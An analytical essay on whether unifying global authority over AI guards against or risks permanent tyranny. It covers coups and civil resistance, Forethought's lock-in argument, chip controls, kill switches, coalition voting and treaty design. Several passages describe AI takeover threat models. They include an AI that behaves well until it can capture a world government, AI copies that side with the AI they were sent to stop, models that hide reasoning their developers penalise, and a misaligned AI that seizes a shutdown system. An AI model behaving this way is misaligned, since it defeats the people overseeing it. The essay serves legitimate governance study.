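A writer on LessWrong suggests Tokugawa Japan as an imperfect test of how isolated regimes behave. The Tokugawa shoguns defeated their last great rivals in 1615, soon closed the country to most foreigners, and stayed in power for another two and a half centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate fell 15 years later. This fits Caplan's account well, but it is a single case, the shoguns were not totalitarian, and the lords who overthrew them had their own armies.

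Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, is more concerned about people who want to leave. Emigration saves those who get out and can also weaken the regime. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria. Tens of thousands went, and the Berlin Wall opened two months later. Somin concedes that a world government might remove barriers between its provinces, making it easier than it is now to escape a bad governor, but nobody could escape the world government itself.

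### How likely is a permanent tyranny?

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more at 5 per cent. If the number of independent countries does not fall in that period, his estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25 per cent. He admits that these figures are guesses and offers them to make disagreements clearer.

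His estimates of lasting totalitarianism, 5 per cent overall and 25 per cent under a world government, imply that he put the chance of a single world government in that period at no more than 20 per cent. He also gave a world government a 75 per cent chance of avoiding lasting totalitarianism. The rise from 0.1 to 25 per cent is not purely the effect of unification, because a totalitarian state might be what unified the world.

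Caplan thought that unlikely, and expected any world government to begin as a democracy. In a footnote, he reports Bostrom's objections that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does, and that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that modern communications would stop the leading country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others. Rival AI developers have so far tended to catch up within months, which supports his answer. But it would fail if AI sped up research so much that a lead of a few months was decisive.

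Somin imagines a democratic world government that has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance that it becomes one is 63 per cent, not 37 per cent as he says, which is the chance that the democracy survives (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). The correction strengthens his argument, although the 1 per cent is only an illustration. He guesses that global totalitarianism within a century or two is far less than 50 per cent likely, even if somebody establishes a world government.

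National democracies can fail too, so much depends on how soon people can restore them. Suppose a democracy has a chance d of failing each year, and a dictatorship has a chance r of ending. Over the long run, the share of time spent under dictatorship is

d / (d + r).

If a democracy has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance of ending, so that dictatorships last 20 years on average, people live under dictatorship about 17 per cent of the time. If the dictatorship's yearly chance of ending falls to 0.1 per cent, that share rises to about 91 per cent. On this measure, making dictatorships fifty times less likely to end each year does as much harm as making democracies fifty times more likely to fail.

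The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, puts the chance of such a regime in roughly the next century below 1 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent over ten centuries is close to that, at about 0.5 per cent per century if spread evenly. The agreement proves little, because both estimates rest on guesses. For example, 80,000 Hours guesses that a dictator who tried to entrench himself with AI would have only a 5 per cent chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist him. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to resist him.

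### How autocrats have lost power

Records of how authoritarian leaders lost power should show whether foreign pressure was the main thing that ended dictatorships. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, gives the cause for 303 leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes leaders who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as an election.

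| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether soldiers or party colleagues carried it out. One of his examples is Leonid Brezhnev replacing Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

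A world government would completely eliminate only one of these causes, foreign intervention, which accounts for one removal in 19. Automation could prevent a much larger share of removals. A coup needs officials or officers who will turn on their leader, and an uprising usually needs soldiers who refuse to fire, so both would become much harder if obedient machines did those jobs. On these figures, a world government with human staff would be easier to overthrow than a national government run by machines.

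That comparison probably understates the role of foreign rivals. Svolik found that some rulers gain so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. These rulers usually lose office in other ways: a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. An AI-backed ruler would resemble these men more than the average dictator, so the high number of past coups gives less reason to expect that allies would remove such a ruler.

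The count also can't be used to test Caplan's claim about successors, because it leaves out Stalin, Mao and everyone else who died naturally in office. Old age has little effect on how long most dictators rule. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, according to which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Caplan may still be right about the few who have already dealt with every rival.

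Foreign countries can also help bring down a regime without invading it. They can show its people that another way of life is possible, shelter its exiles, and supply its opponents or stop supplying the regime. Svolik's table has no category for these kinds of influence. Ayatollah Khomeini led the last months of the Iranian revolution from a village near Paris. When the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, communist governments had already collapsed in several neighbouring countries, and the Soviet Union was no longer willing to rescue the rest.

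Rival states also keep dictators in power. Soviet tanks saved communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. A good world government would stop such rescues, so losing outside powers would have some benefit for people who want to be rid of a local tyrant.

The period matters as well, because Svolik's figures begin just after the Second World War, which destroyed several dictatorships. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016, including democracies and colonies. Over that longer period, war between states and foreign intervention each ended more regimes than popular uprisings did. Coups were very common, as in Svolik's data, and so were changes that the rulers themselves guided. The guided changes give Caplan some support, because he thinks totalitarian states usually soften through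 reform from the top. But Djuve and colleagues also count colonies moving to self-rule as guided changes, so the category is much wider than the reforms he describes.

Removing a leader often leaves the regime in place. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, tracked 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of those regimes gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than one leadership change in four led to democracy. In Iran, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader in February 2026, but the Islamic Republic was still fighting in December.

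Geddes and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that democracy is less likely to follow a dictatorship when opponents force it out, when it ends violently, or when one man had wide personal control over policy. An invasion to remove an AI-backed ruler would often meet all three conditions. Even if the invaders won, another dictator might take control of the AI.

### What makes civil resistance work

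Ceaușescu's last days show how unarmed people can bring down a government with an army. He called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against the population, and he was arrested within three days.

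The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They credit the difference mainly to size, since far more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla band, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers. Critics reply that the movements that choose nonviolence are the ones already able to draw large crowds, so some of the success may come from the kind of movement rather than its methods. On either view, large crowds help because the regime depends on people.

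Strikes work because a regime also depends on its workers. At the end of 1978, striking oil workers almost stopped Iran's oil exports, which paid for the Shah's government. A regime that used robots to run its oilfields would not be vulnerable to such a strike.

Civil resistance has been failing more often, even against governments with human soldiers. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Campaigns had become smaller and relied more on street protests and less on strikes. Governments have also learned to use digital surveillance against organisers. Nobody has shown how much surveillance contributed to the decline, which began well before any army was automated.

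### How AI could make a regime permanent

In 2008 Caplan considered how technology might solve a totalitarian state's succession problem, through brain scans that could expose secret doubters, psychiatric drugs that might make people more docile, genetic screening for obedience, and life extension for the leader. He thought better surveillance alone would add little, because the Soviet state after Stalin had kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. AI offers a simpler solution, because the regime could stop relying on human successors and staff.

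*AGI and Lock-in* explains how this might happen. Forethought argues that it would be feasible but does not claim that it is likely. The argument requires AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but it does not require superintelligence.

**Goals that do not change.** A constitution preserves its founders' words, but once they are dead nobody can ask them about a case they never imagined. A stored AI could learn in detail what the founders wanted and answer new questions on their behalf. The institution could protect it from damage by keeping several copies and following the answer most of them gave. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, the majority would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. An earthquake or a bomb could ruin every copy in one building, so the institution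 would spread them around the world.

An AI has to keep learning about a changing world to govern it, and what it learns might shift its values, which is harder to guard against than damage. Forethought suggests that, for a difficult decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief them in different ways, and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep that argument from them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change, much as Caplan expected of a totalitarian world state.

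**AI officials may never die or defect.** They would not age, and if opponents destroyed one, another copy could take over. The regime could test them in thousands of simulated crises before trusting them with a real one. If they all shared its goal, none would refuse orders or try to seize power. The regime might even survive a dictator's death, since the AIs could keep following his instructions.

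An institution that could build any number of loyal AI systems could assign one to watch each person. This would have been unaffordable at 2022 prices, when, according to Forethought, about US$10 an hour would rent enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain. Running that all year would cost US$87,600 per person, which for 8 billion people is more than five times the world's annual output today.

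The argument therefore relies on prices falling. Forethought estimates that they have historically fallen by a factor of roughly 6 to 300 per decade. After one more decade, watching everyone would still cost about 90 per cent of today's world output at the slowest rate, or about 2 per cent at the fastest. AI might also make the world much richer, and a regime would hardly need to watch everyone with human-level attention all the time. Forethought thinks the regime might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or leaving for space.

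Past dictators censored their critics because criticism might spread to the army. A ruler with an army of loyal machines could let people complain as much as they liked. So free speech under an AI-backed government would not be good evidence that people could still remove it.

### If the assumptions fail

All this assumes that someone has solved the alignment problem well enough to build AI that reliably pursues its makers' chosen goals. Forethought thinks solving a fairly easy version of the problem would be enough. The AI would need only human-level ability, and a dominant institution could spend years testing it without pressure from competitors. Even so, Forethought is less sure of this step than of storing goals or of a dominant institution's power.

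If alignment fails completely, Forethought expects misaligned AI to rule instead, with goals that nobody chose. Forethought does not discuss whether such a government would be stable. The AI systems running it might turn on one another, but people could easily have no part in that conflict, and the winner would have no particular reason to free them.

A partial failure could help the regime's opponents. A ruler who found that his machines sometimes disobeyed might keep human officers, who can refuse orders, as a safeguard. Opponents might also exploit a flaw in the AI, but the same flaw could make the machines shoot without orders.

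The other main assumption is uncontested military and economic dominance. Without it, the institution would have rivals and could not safely stagnate. It would have to keep upgrading its AI staff, and each upgrade could change their goals. Caplan's dilemma would then return, with new models in place of new leaders. A rival could also defeat the institution in a war.

Even a dominant institution might be seriously vulnerable to hacking. Cybersecurity is Forethought's main uncertainty about attacks from within, because a hack that did limited damage in a divided world might do damage everywhere in a centralised one. Rebels who couldn't defeat the regime's machines in battle might still manage to corrupt them. The regime would probably watch programmers more closely than protesters, since it would know about this weakness too.

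Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by refusing to change. Nobody has experience of institutions that last that long, but a coercive regime would be bad enough if it lasted 300 years, since it would outlive everyone it first oppressed and their grandchildren.

### Where the AI holds power

Enforcement against any of these regimes takes the same five steps as enforcement against a company. Who could still carry out those steps depends on whether the AI runs one state, controls part of a world government, or heads it.

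| Step | AI runs one state | AI controls part of a world government | AI is at the top of a world government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Foreign governments use satellites, spies and refugees' accounts | Central inspectors demand records and enter buildings | Subjects may notice, but have no independent authority to tell |
| Decide | Each foreign government judges for itself | A central court or cabinet gives a binding order | The AI controls whoever would give the order |
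| Act | Embargo, help for opponents, sabotage or war | Police or troops cut the power | Only people or machines outside the AI's control can act |
| Hold | Occupation, or containment for decades | Permanent police and new managers | Rebels must find every copy and build a new government |
| Correct | Foreign governments can lift an embargo, but cannot undo a war | The AI's former managers can appeal | The rebels have nobody above them to correct their mistakes |

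An AI that governed a single country would be hard to remove by assassination, because it would be software with copies. Ordinary sanctions would also be less effective than they are now, because they work partly by making subjects and officials unhappy with the government, and an AI government might not need either group. A chip embargo would force it to run on hardware that wore out and became outdated, unless it could make advanced chips itself.

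The example of freer countries would influence any human officials the AI still used, but probably not the AI itself, which has no reason to want those countries' consumer goods. So this pressure, which Caplan considers the most important, would weaken even without a world government. People who escaped could still find refuge abroad, and falling behind other countries would still be militarily dangerous for the regime.

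Other states would have to choose between war and containment. In a war they would face machines that do not surrender out of exhaustion, possibly armed with nuclear weapons. Containment is safer in the short run, and it worked for four decades against the Soviet Union, but it would leave the AI's subjects under its rule for as long as it lasted. Other states would also have to stop the AI from copying itself abroad and improve their weapons at least as fast as the AI-run state did. Otherwise, their position would weaken every year they waited.

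Of the three situations, a world government helps most when the AI controls only part of it. Suppose an AI that runs one region's police starts to ignore orders from the capital. Today that region might be a sovereign state, and outsiders would need a treaty, a threat or an army to intervene. A world government could treat the matter as a crime and send officers to shut down the AI's computers.

A world government could help remove such a regime only while it was stronger than the regime. If the AI controlled the armed forces of the United States or China, an attempt to shut it down could start a civil war. The world government would also need police that didn't depend on copies of the same AI, because those copies might side with the AI they were sent to stop. A clever AI would also have good reason to behave well until it could take over the world government too, so inspectors might not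 find a crime until it was too late to punish it.

An AI at the head of a world government would have no foreign enemies. One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that revolution, secession and civil war would continue under a single government, and Waltz had made a similar argument. This is a good objection to Caplan if the government has human staff, as the 205 coups Svolik counted suggest. It is much weaker if the staff are machines that share the ruler's goals, because the population might then have no means of winning, however rebellious it was.

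A regime in which humans still ruled through the AI could offer two opportunities for removal that an AI ruling alone would not. Members of a council of five who each controlled some of the machines might quarrel and stage a coup, or a sole ruler could die without leaving clear instructions.

A regime that AI runs or sustains might still allow peaceful change. Forethought points out that an institution able to prevent revolutions could let people change the system by voting. An AI that sincerely followed a democratic constitution would step down if it lost an election, so nobody would need to overthrow it. But voters could not verify its sincerity before it lost, and they could do nothing if it refused to step down.

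Forethought also expects that a regime could become permanent gradually. It might begin with only enough control to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries. During those decades it would probably still need people to run its mines, power stations and chip factories, and some of its soldiers might be human. These people could strike or refuse orders, as the Iranian oil workers and the Romanian army did. Their power to do so would shrink as machines took over their jobs.

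## Choosing how much authority to unify

A world authority could stop breaches that separate states would miss, but nobody outside it could help if the wrong person took it over. A simple calculation shows how good separate states must be at stopping one another for a divided world to be safer.

### A comparison on invented figures

Suppose 20 states are able to build a forbidden AI, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in any year. When one tries, the others stop it with probability q. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a given year is

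1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − q))²⁰,

or roughly 0.2 × (1 − q). Now suppose that a single world authority prevents every breach, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of capture by someone whom nobody can then remove. The two yearly risks are about equal when q is 0.95.

| Arrangement | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 states, q = 0.50 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 20 states, q = 0.80 | 3.9% | 86.5% |
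| 20 states, q = 0.95 | 1.0% | 39.4% |
| 20 states, q = 0.99 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| One world authority | 1.0% | 39.5% |

If n is the number of states, b each one's yearly chance of a breach and c the authority's yearly chance of capture, the break-even point is approximately

q = 1 − c / (n × b).

If only five states could build the AI, then to match the world authority they would need to stop 80 per cent of attempts. If better safeguards cut the authority's chance of capture to 0.1 per cent, the 20 states would need to stop 99.5 per cent of attempts.

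Even 95 per cent is a high standard. Five countries have built nuclear weapons since 1964, so q would have been 0.95 over that period only if other states had stopped 95 further attempts. Far fewer countries than that have ever had a weapons programme. States might try harder to stop an AI that they thought could kill everyone.

States also differ in how easily others can stop them. Suppose other states would stop 99 per cent of attempts by 18 weaker states but only 30 per cent of attempts by two great powers. The yearly risk would be about 1.6 per cent, with nearly nine-tenths of it coming from the great powers. A world authority would therefore be most useful against the states that are hardest for it to control. If it could not control them, the assumption that it prevents every breach would also be false.

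The model also treats failures as independent, but a cheap new training method could tempt many states at once, or a faulty AI model could mislead all their intelligence agencies. A 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a common failure that left nobody able to intervene would raise the break-even q to 0.975.

The calculation also leaves out war. With q at 0.95, states would have to stop a neighbour about once every five years. If one in 20 of those interventions started a major war, the yearly risk of such a war would be about 0.95 per cent, nearly as large as the risk of an unstopped breach. A world authority might also face civil wars over enforcement, so the risk of war does not count only against a divided world.

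Finally, in the model, a breach and a capture are equally bad. If capture is five times as bad, q needs to be only 0.75, and if a breach is five times as bad, q must be 0.99. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will therefore accept more central authority than someone who mainly fears permanent tyranny. The two losses can also overlap, because a state that broke the ban and succeeded might then rule everyone else.

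In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four arrangements by judgement instead of calculation. The first is a jointly built "off switch" for AI, leading to a worldwide halt. The others are an American project that seeks global control, light regulation of private companies, and mutual threats of sabotage.

| Arrangement | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
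|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Both work at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, so the favorable ratings in the first row are unsurprising. But even they did not rate their preferred arrangement as low-risk for lock-in, and they call it difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy".

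### Unifying control of chips only

A central body might need authority over only one ingredient of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are the best candidate. Large clusters are easy to detect, owners can keep others from using them, regulators can measure their computing power, and a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. Data, algorithms and finished models are much easier to copy and share.

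A chip authority could begin with an international registry. It could also have manufacturers restrict how fast chips communicate outside a small approved group, so that buyers could use them but not link thousands together to train a frontier model. The strictest version puts a licence on each chip. The regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if it expired.

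This would be much narrower than a world government. The authority would not need an army to deal with ordinary breaches, or any power over courts, taxes or schools. But whoever controlled the licences could become very powerful if hospitals, banks and armies depended on AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that a criminal or a misaligned AI could take over a remote shutdown system, and that governments could use control of computing to suppress dissent. They suggest leaving small-scale computing alone, controlling computing only where the danger justifies acting in advance, and reviewing the controls periodically.

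Algorithmic progress would make it harder to keep the promise to leave small users alone. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored. At the rate of progress it assumes, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 16 in a little under six years. The authority would then have to inspect much smaller users or let that level of AI ability spread.

Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models of each period will probably still need huge clusters. If so, chip control could still determine who reaches a new ability first, and the delay might give others time to prepare defences. Chip control would not keep the ability scarce for ever, and it would miss specialised models that need little computing but could still be dangerous.

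Who would run the authority also matters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that poorer countries may get verification systems they can use but not govern. A government in that position has a reason to buy uncontrolled chips if anyone offers them.

### Making several states agree

States could divide the controls over AI among themselves instead of creating one authority. It matters a great deal whether they share the power to start a training run or the power to stop one.

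Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would begin a very large computing job only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. They call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases, and compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that keep one person from using a bomb alone.

Suppose five states must all sign, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging any proposal. All five would wrongly approve a dangerous run in only one in 100,000 cases, but at least one would wrongly block a safe run 41 per cent of the time. If three signatures out of five were enough, each kind of mistake would happen in about 0.9 per cent of cases. Unanimity makes sense if a single dangerous run could kill everyone, but it also lets any member withhold its signature from a harmless medical model until it gets a concession on trade.

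The signatories would also need to know what they were approving, but details of a training run may be commercial or military secrets. Cryptographic proofs might one day confirm particular facts about a run without revealing the rest.

A shared stop switch would spread the power to halt AI among states. An international body could keep most advanced chips in a few data centres, which any 30 per cent of member states could shut down. The data centres would be far from cities, so that a state with missiles could destroy them as a last resort without killing many people. This amounts to multi-sovereign deterrence, in which states keep the means to stop both one another and the body they created.

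In the model above, nobody could stop a captured authority. If states with switches and missiles could stop half of all captures, the yearly risk would fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. That is a large gain for people worried about permanent tyranny, but it depends on the states acting before the captured body learns to disable their switches or shoot down their missiles. Leaving states with these powers also brings back much of the danger of war. And in a body of 20 members, six could threaten to turn off the AI that the other 14 rely on.

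Barnett and Scher point out that any system based on sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough that terrorists can't steal a model, but open enough that rival governments can see their progress and damage them. Nobody knows whether projects can stay within that range as their security improves.

### A coalition with weighted votes

A few states could also build AGI together and forbid anyone else to build it. Forethought argues that the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. It wants governments to run such a project because a private company's AI might obey only the company's chief executive. It also wants the project to have democratic members, fixed and weighted votes, a time limit, and assurances for outsiders. It holds these views weakly, and says only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable.

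Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the conditions into a detailed plan. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

**Democratic members.** Forethought thinks a global democracy is unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up a lot of power. It also thinks that pushing hard for one could make the US government more likely to build AGI alone. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to 8 billion adds fewer than two. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to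 join.

The argument from orders of magnitude is a weak defence of excluding people. By the same reasoning, a country could take the vote away from nine-tenths of its citizens, because the number of voters would fall by only one order of magnitude. The practical argument is better, but it also applies to the alternative, because China may be no more willing to accept rule by an American coalition than the United States is to accept a global vote. Forethought would let China join the coalition later as a non-founding member. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts Western clubs, which expect members to share democratic values, with a body proposed by China that would admit states whatever their political system. The open body could include more of the countries that need restraining, but its members would probably agree on less.

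Forethought proposes fixed voting shares tied to investment. If each person had a vote instead, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. If each country had one, Forethought calculates that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Under its plan, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

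Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the vote, could make them alone. Major decisions, including any decision to enforce the agreement, would need two-thirds. The other holders would together have only 48 per cent, so they could never vote to enforce the rules against the United States.

The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States much either. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and those votes lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, which would stop the United States from making them alone. The draft treaty text leaves that requirement out, and anyone adopting the plan should restore it.

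Forethought relies on hardware for stronger protection. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model and divide it among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could use it. If each founder had a 1 per cent yearly chance of misusing its kill switch or losing it to a hacker, at least one such failure would occur in about 8.6 per cent of years. That risk seems acceptable if the result is an outage and the alternative is an American takeover.

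The International Monetary Fund (IMF) already uses weighted voting, and its decisions require 50, 70 or 85 per cent of the votes, depending on the decision. By one measure in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), six of its 191 members hold 66 per cent of the voting power. Other countries have still joined, but they might be less willing to join a world government that commanded an army of machines.

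Forethought wants the first rules to expire no later than five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. People could then design permanent rules with more experience and with AGI's help.

The precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over some European members. The founders had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

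The United States kept that promise while it still needed foreign ground stations and wanted to win friends during the Cold War. A country with superintelligence might need neither. The kill switches and the divided model would have to stay in place until the renegotiation. Otherwise, the other members would be relying on that country's goodwill.

Countries that stayed out but trained no forbidden models would get cheap access to AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The project would divide half of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing equally among them and the other half by population. India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, would get around 0.9 per cent of the project. A government might reasonably doubt that this made up for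 letting nine other countries control the most powerful technology in the world.

A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raised a different objection, that a project with many members could hardly stop its technology from spreading. Forethought concedes that more participants could make security harder. It favours a multilateral project only tentatively and also worries about bureaucracy and concentration of power.

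### AI agents that obey treaties

A government's promise to outsiders would be easier to believe if its AI refused to break it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. These agents would not add a layer of government above states.

Before acting, such an agent would identify and interpret any parts of the treaty that its plan might breach. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a court or arbitration body attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that its plan was illegal. If that chance exceeded a limit set by the member states, it would reject the plan and look for another way to do the job.

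Without such a constraint, AI could make treaties harder to keep. A human official ordered to break a treaty might object, leak the order or fear prosecution, but an AI that was loyal and indifferent to law would not. It might also break the treaty without an order if it judged that its government would benefit, and other governments could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to. Treaty-following agents could reduce this suspicion with less intrusive inspections. They could also commit a country to sharing AI's benefits before the country became too strong for anyone to force it to share.

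The technology is not ready. In the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary international case, judges gave average to superior scores to AI-written submissions entered anonymously. They found the submissions well organised but weaker in legal analysis. Models' explanations of their decisions do not always match how they reached them, and training can teach models to hide reasoning that their developers penalise. Even rare errors would add up. If a government's agents made a million decisions a day and misread the treaty in one of every 100,000, they would break it ten times a day.

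Even if an AI agent followed the treaty perfectly, the government could use a different one. It could give forbidden work to a department whose agents the treaty did not cover, or replace the agents after the inspectors left. An agent might also argue that the treaty binds states and not software. The member states could rule out that argument by naming the agents in the treaty, but they would still need inspectors to check which agents each government was running. Treaty-following AI could therefore strengthen an agreement that states could already verify, but it would do much less for one they could not.

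### When central bodies have worked

The record of earlier international organisations gives some guidance on how much to centralise. Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew on that record in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), well before anyone proposed Article XII or MAIM.

Central bodies were best at making rules consistent and influential. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without a central body, treaties could undermine each other. The agreement that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and it took decades to correct this. It is also cheaper for poorer countries to take part in one organisation than in many.

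But central bodies were slow to set up and change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree to a 38 per cent cut. At the rate in MIRI's draft, the computing needed for a given result would fall more than 4,000-fold if AI negotiations took that long. Cihon and colleagues thought AI negotiations were especially likely to drag on because a few states have much more at stake than the rest.

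They also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which treaties with stricter rules tend to attract fewer members. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the country later left anyway. For AI, this trade-off favours a strict agreement among the few states able to train frontier models, provided those states can keep chips and stolen models away from everyone else.

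The historical evidence is mixed on whether centralizing authority makes capture easier. A single body gives lobbyists one target, but only powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to every meeting of a scattered system. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body with a manageable task could be valuable, but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would block better attempts. They also doubted that structure was always the real problem. For example, the IMF and the World Bank had American support from the start, and may just have turned American power into institutions.

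They recommended periodic renegotiation and expiry dates to keep a central body from becoming fixed in a bad form. But an expiry date also makes a good agreement easier to escape.

### How an agreement should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly specified how a dissatisfied member could leave. An AI agreement needs both kinds of provision, because a ban that outlasted the danger would deprive the world of the benefits of AI, and some governments would not sign a ban that might never end.

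Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing power used for training. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice.

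The four-month figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. A country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up, and members would need to be able to leave before it finished building. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would have no withdrawal clause.

Earlier withdrawals justify this caution, since three governments left arms treaties to do what the treaties forbade. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and a new naval race followed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

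The proposed notice period also protects members against outsiders better than against one another. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the United States gave four months' notice, China would have too little time to catch up, even if it began at once. The five-year limit favors reluctant members, since a government that wanted the ban to end could refuse both the new conditions and the extension. Companies that expected this would stockpile chips so they could race as soon as the agreement expired. Keeping the old cap in force until members agreed on a new one would prevent that, but fewer states might then sign.

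Ending the ban when AI passes a safety test would be better than ending it on a set date, if such a test could be written. Finke rates progress in safety and preparedness as the most accurate type of condition, but harder to verify than a date. An expert panel could judge that progress, but governments might not accept its judgment. The creation of a joint global AI project would be easier to verify, but if the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the ban in force by staying out.

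A full world government would normally have no exit clause, and a province that tried to leave would be rebelling. Even under a treaty, the right to leave is of little use to a state that has given up what it would need to manage on its own. If a chip authority could turn off a departing member's computers during the notice period, few members would dare to give notice.

### A checklist for judging a proposal

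A reader who has to judge a particular proposal can put these questions to its supporters, following the five steps of enforcement:

- **Detect:** What can inspectors measure, and for how many years will it reveal a dangerous AI as algorithms improve? Can they check the strongest member as thoroughly as the weakest?
- **Decide:** How many votes does it take to find that a breach has occurred? Work this out with the accused state voting for itself, and again with any voteless shares removed.
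- **Act:** Who physically controls the chips, the power supply and the soldiers? What happens if the country where they are located refuses an order?
- **Hold:** Who keeps the project closed after the first raid, and who looks for copies of the model? Does the ban continue if members fail to agree on an extension?
- **Correct:** Who can overrule, shut down or leave the authority if someone captures it? Would they still be able to after ten years of handing over chips, armies and officials to it?
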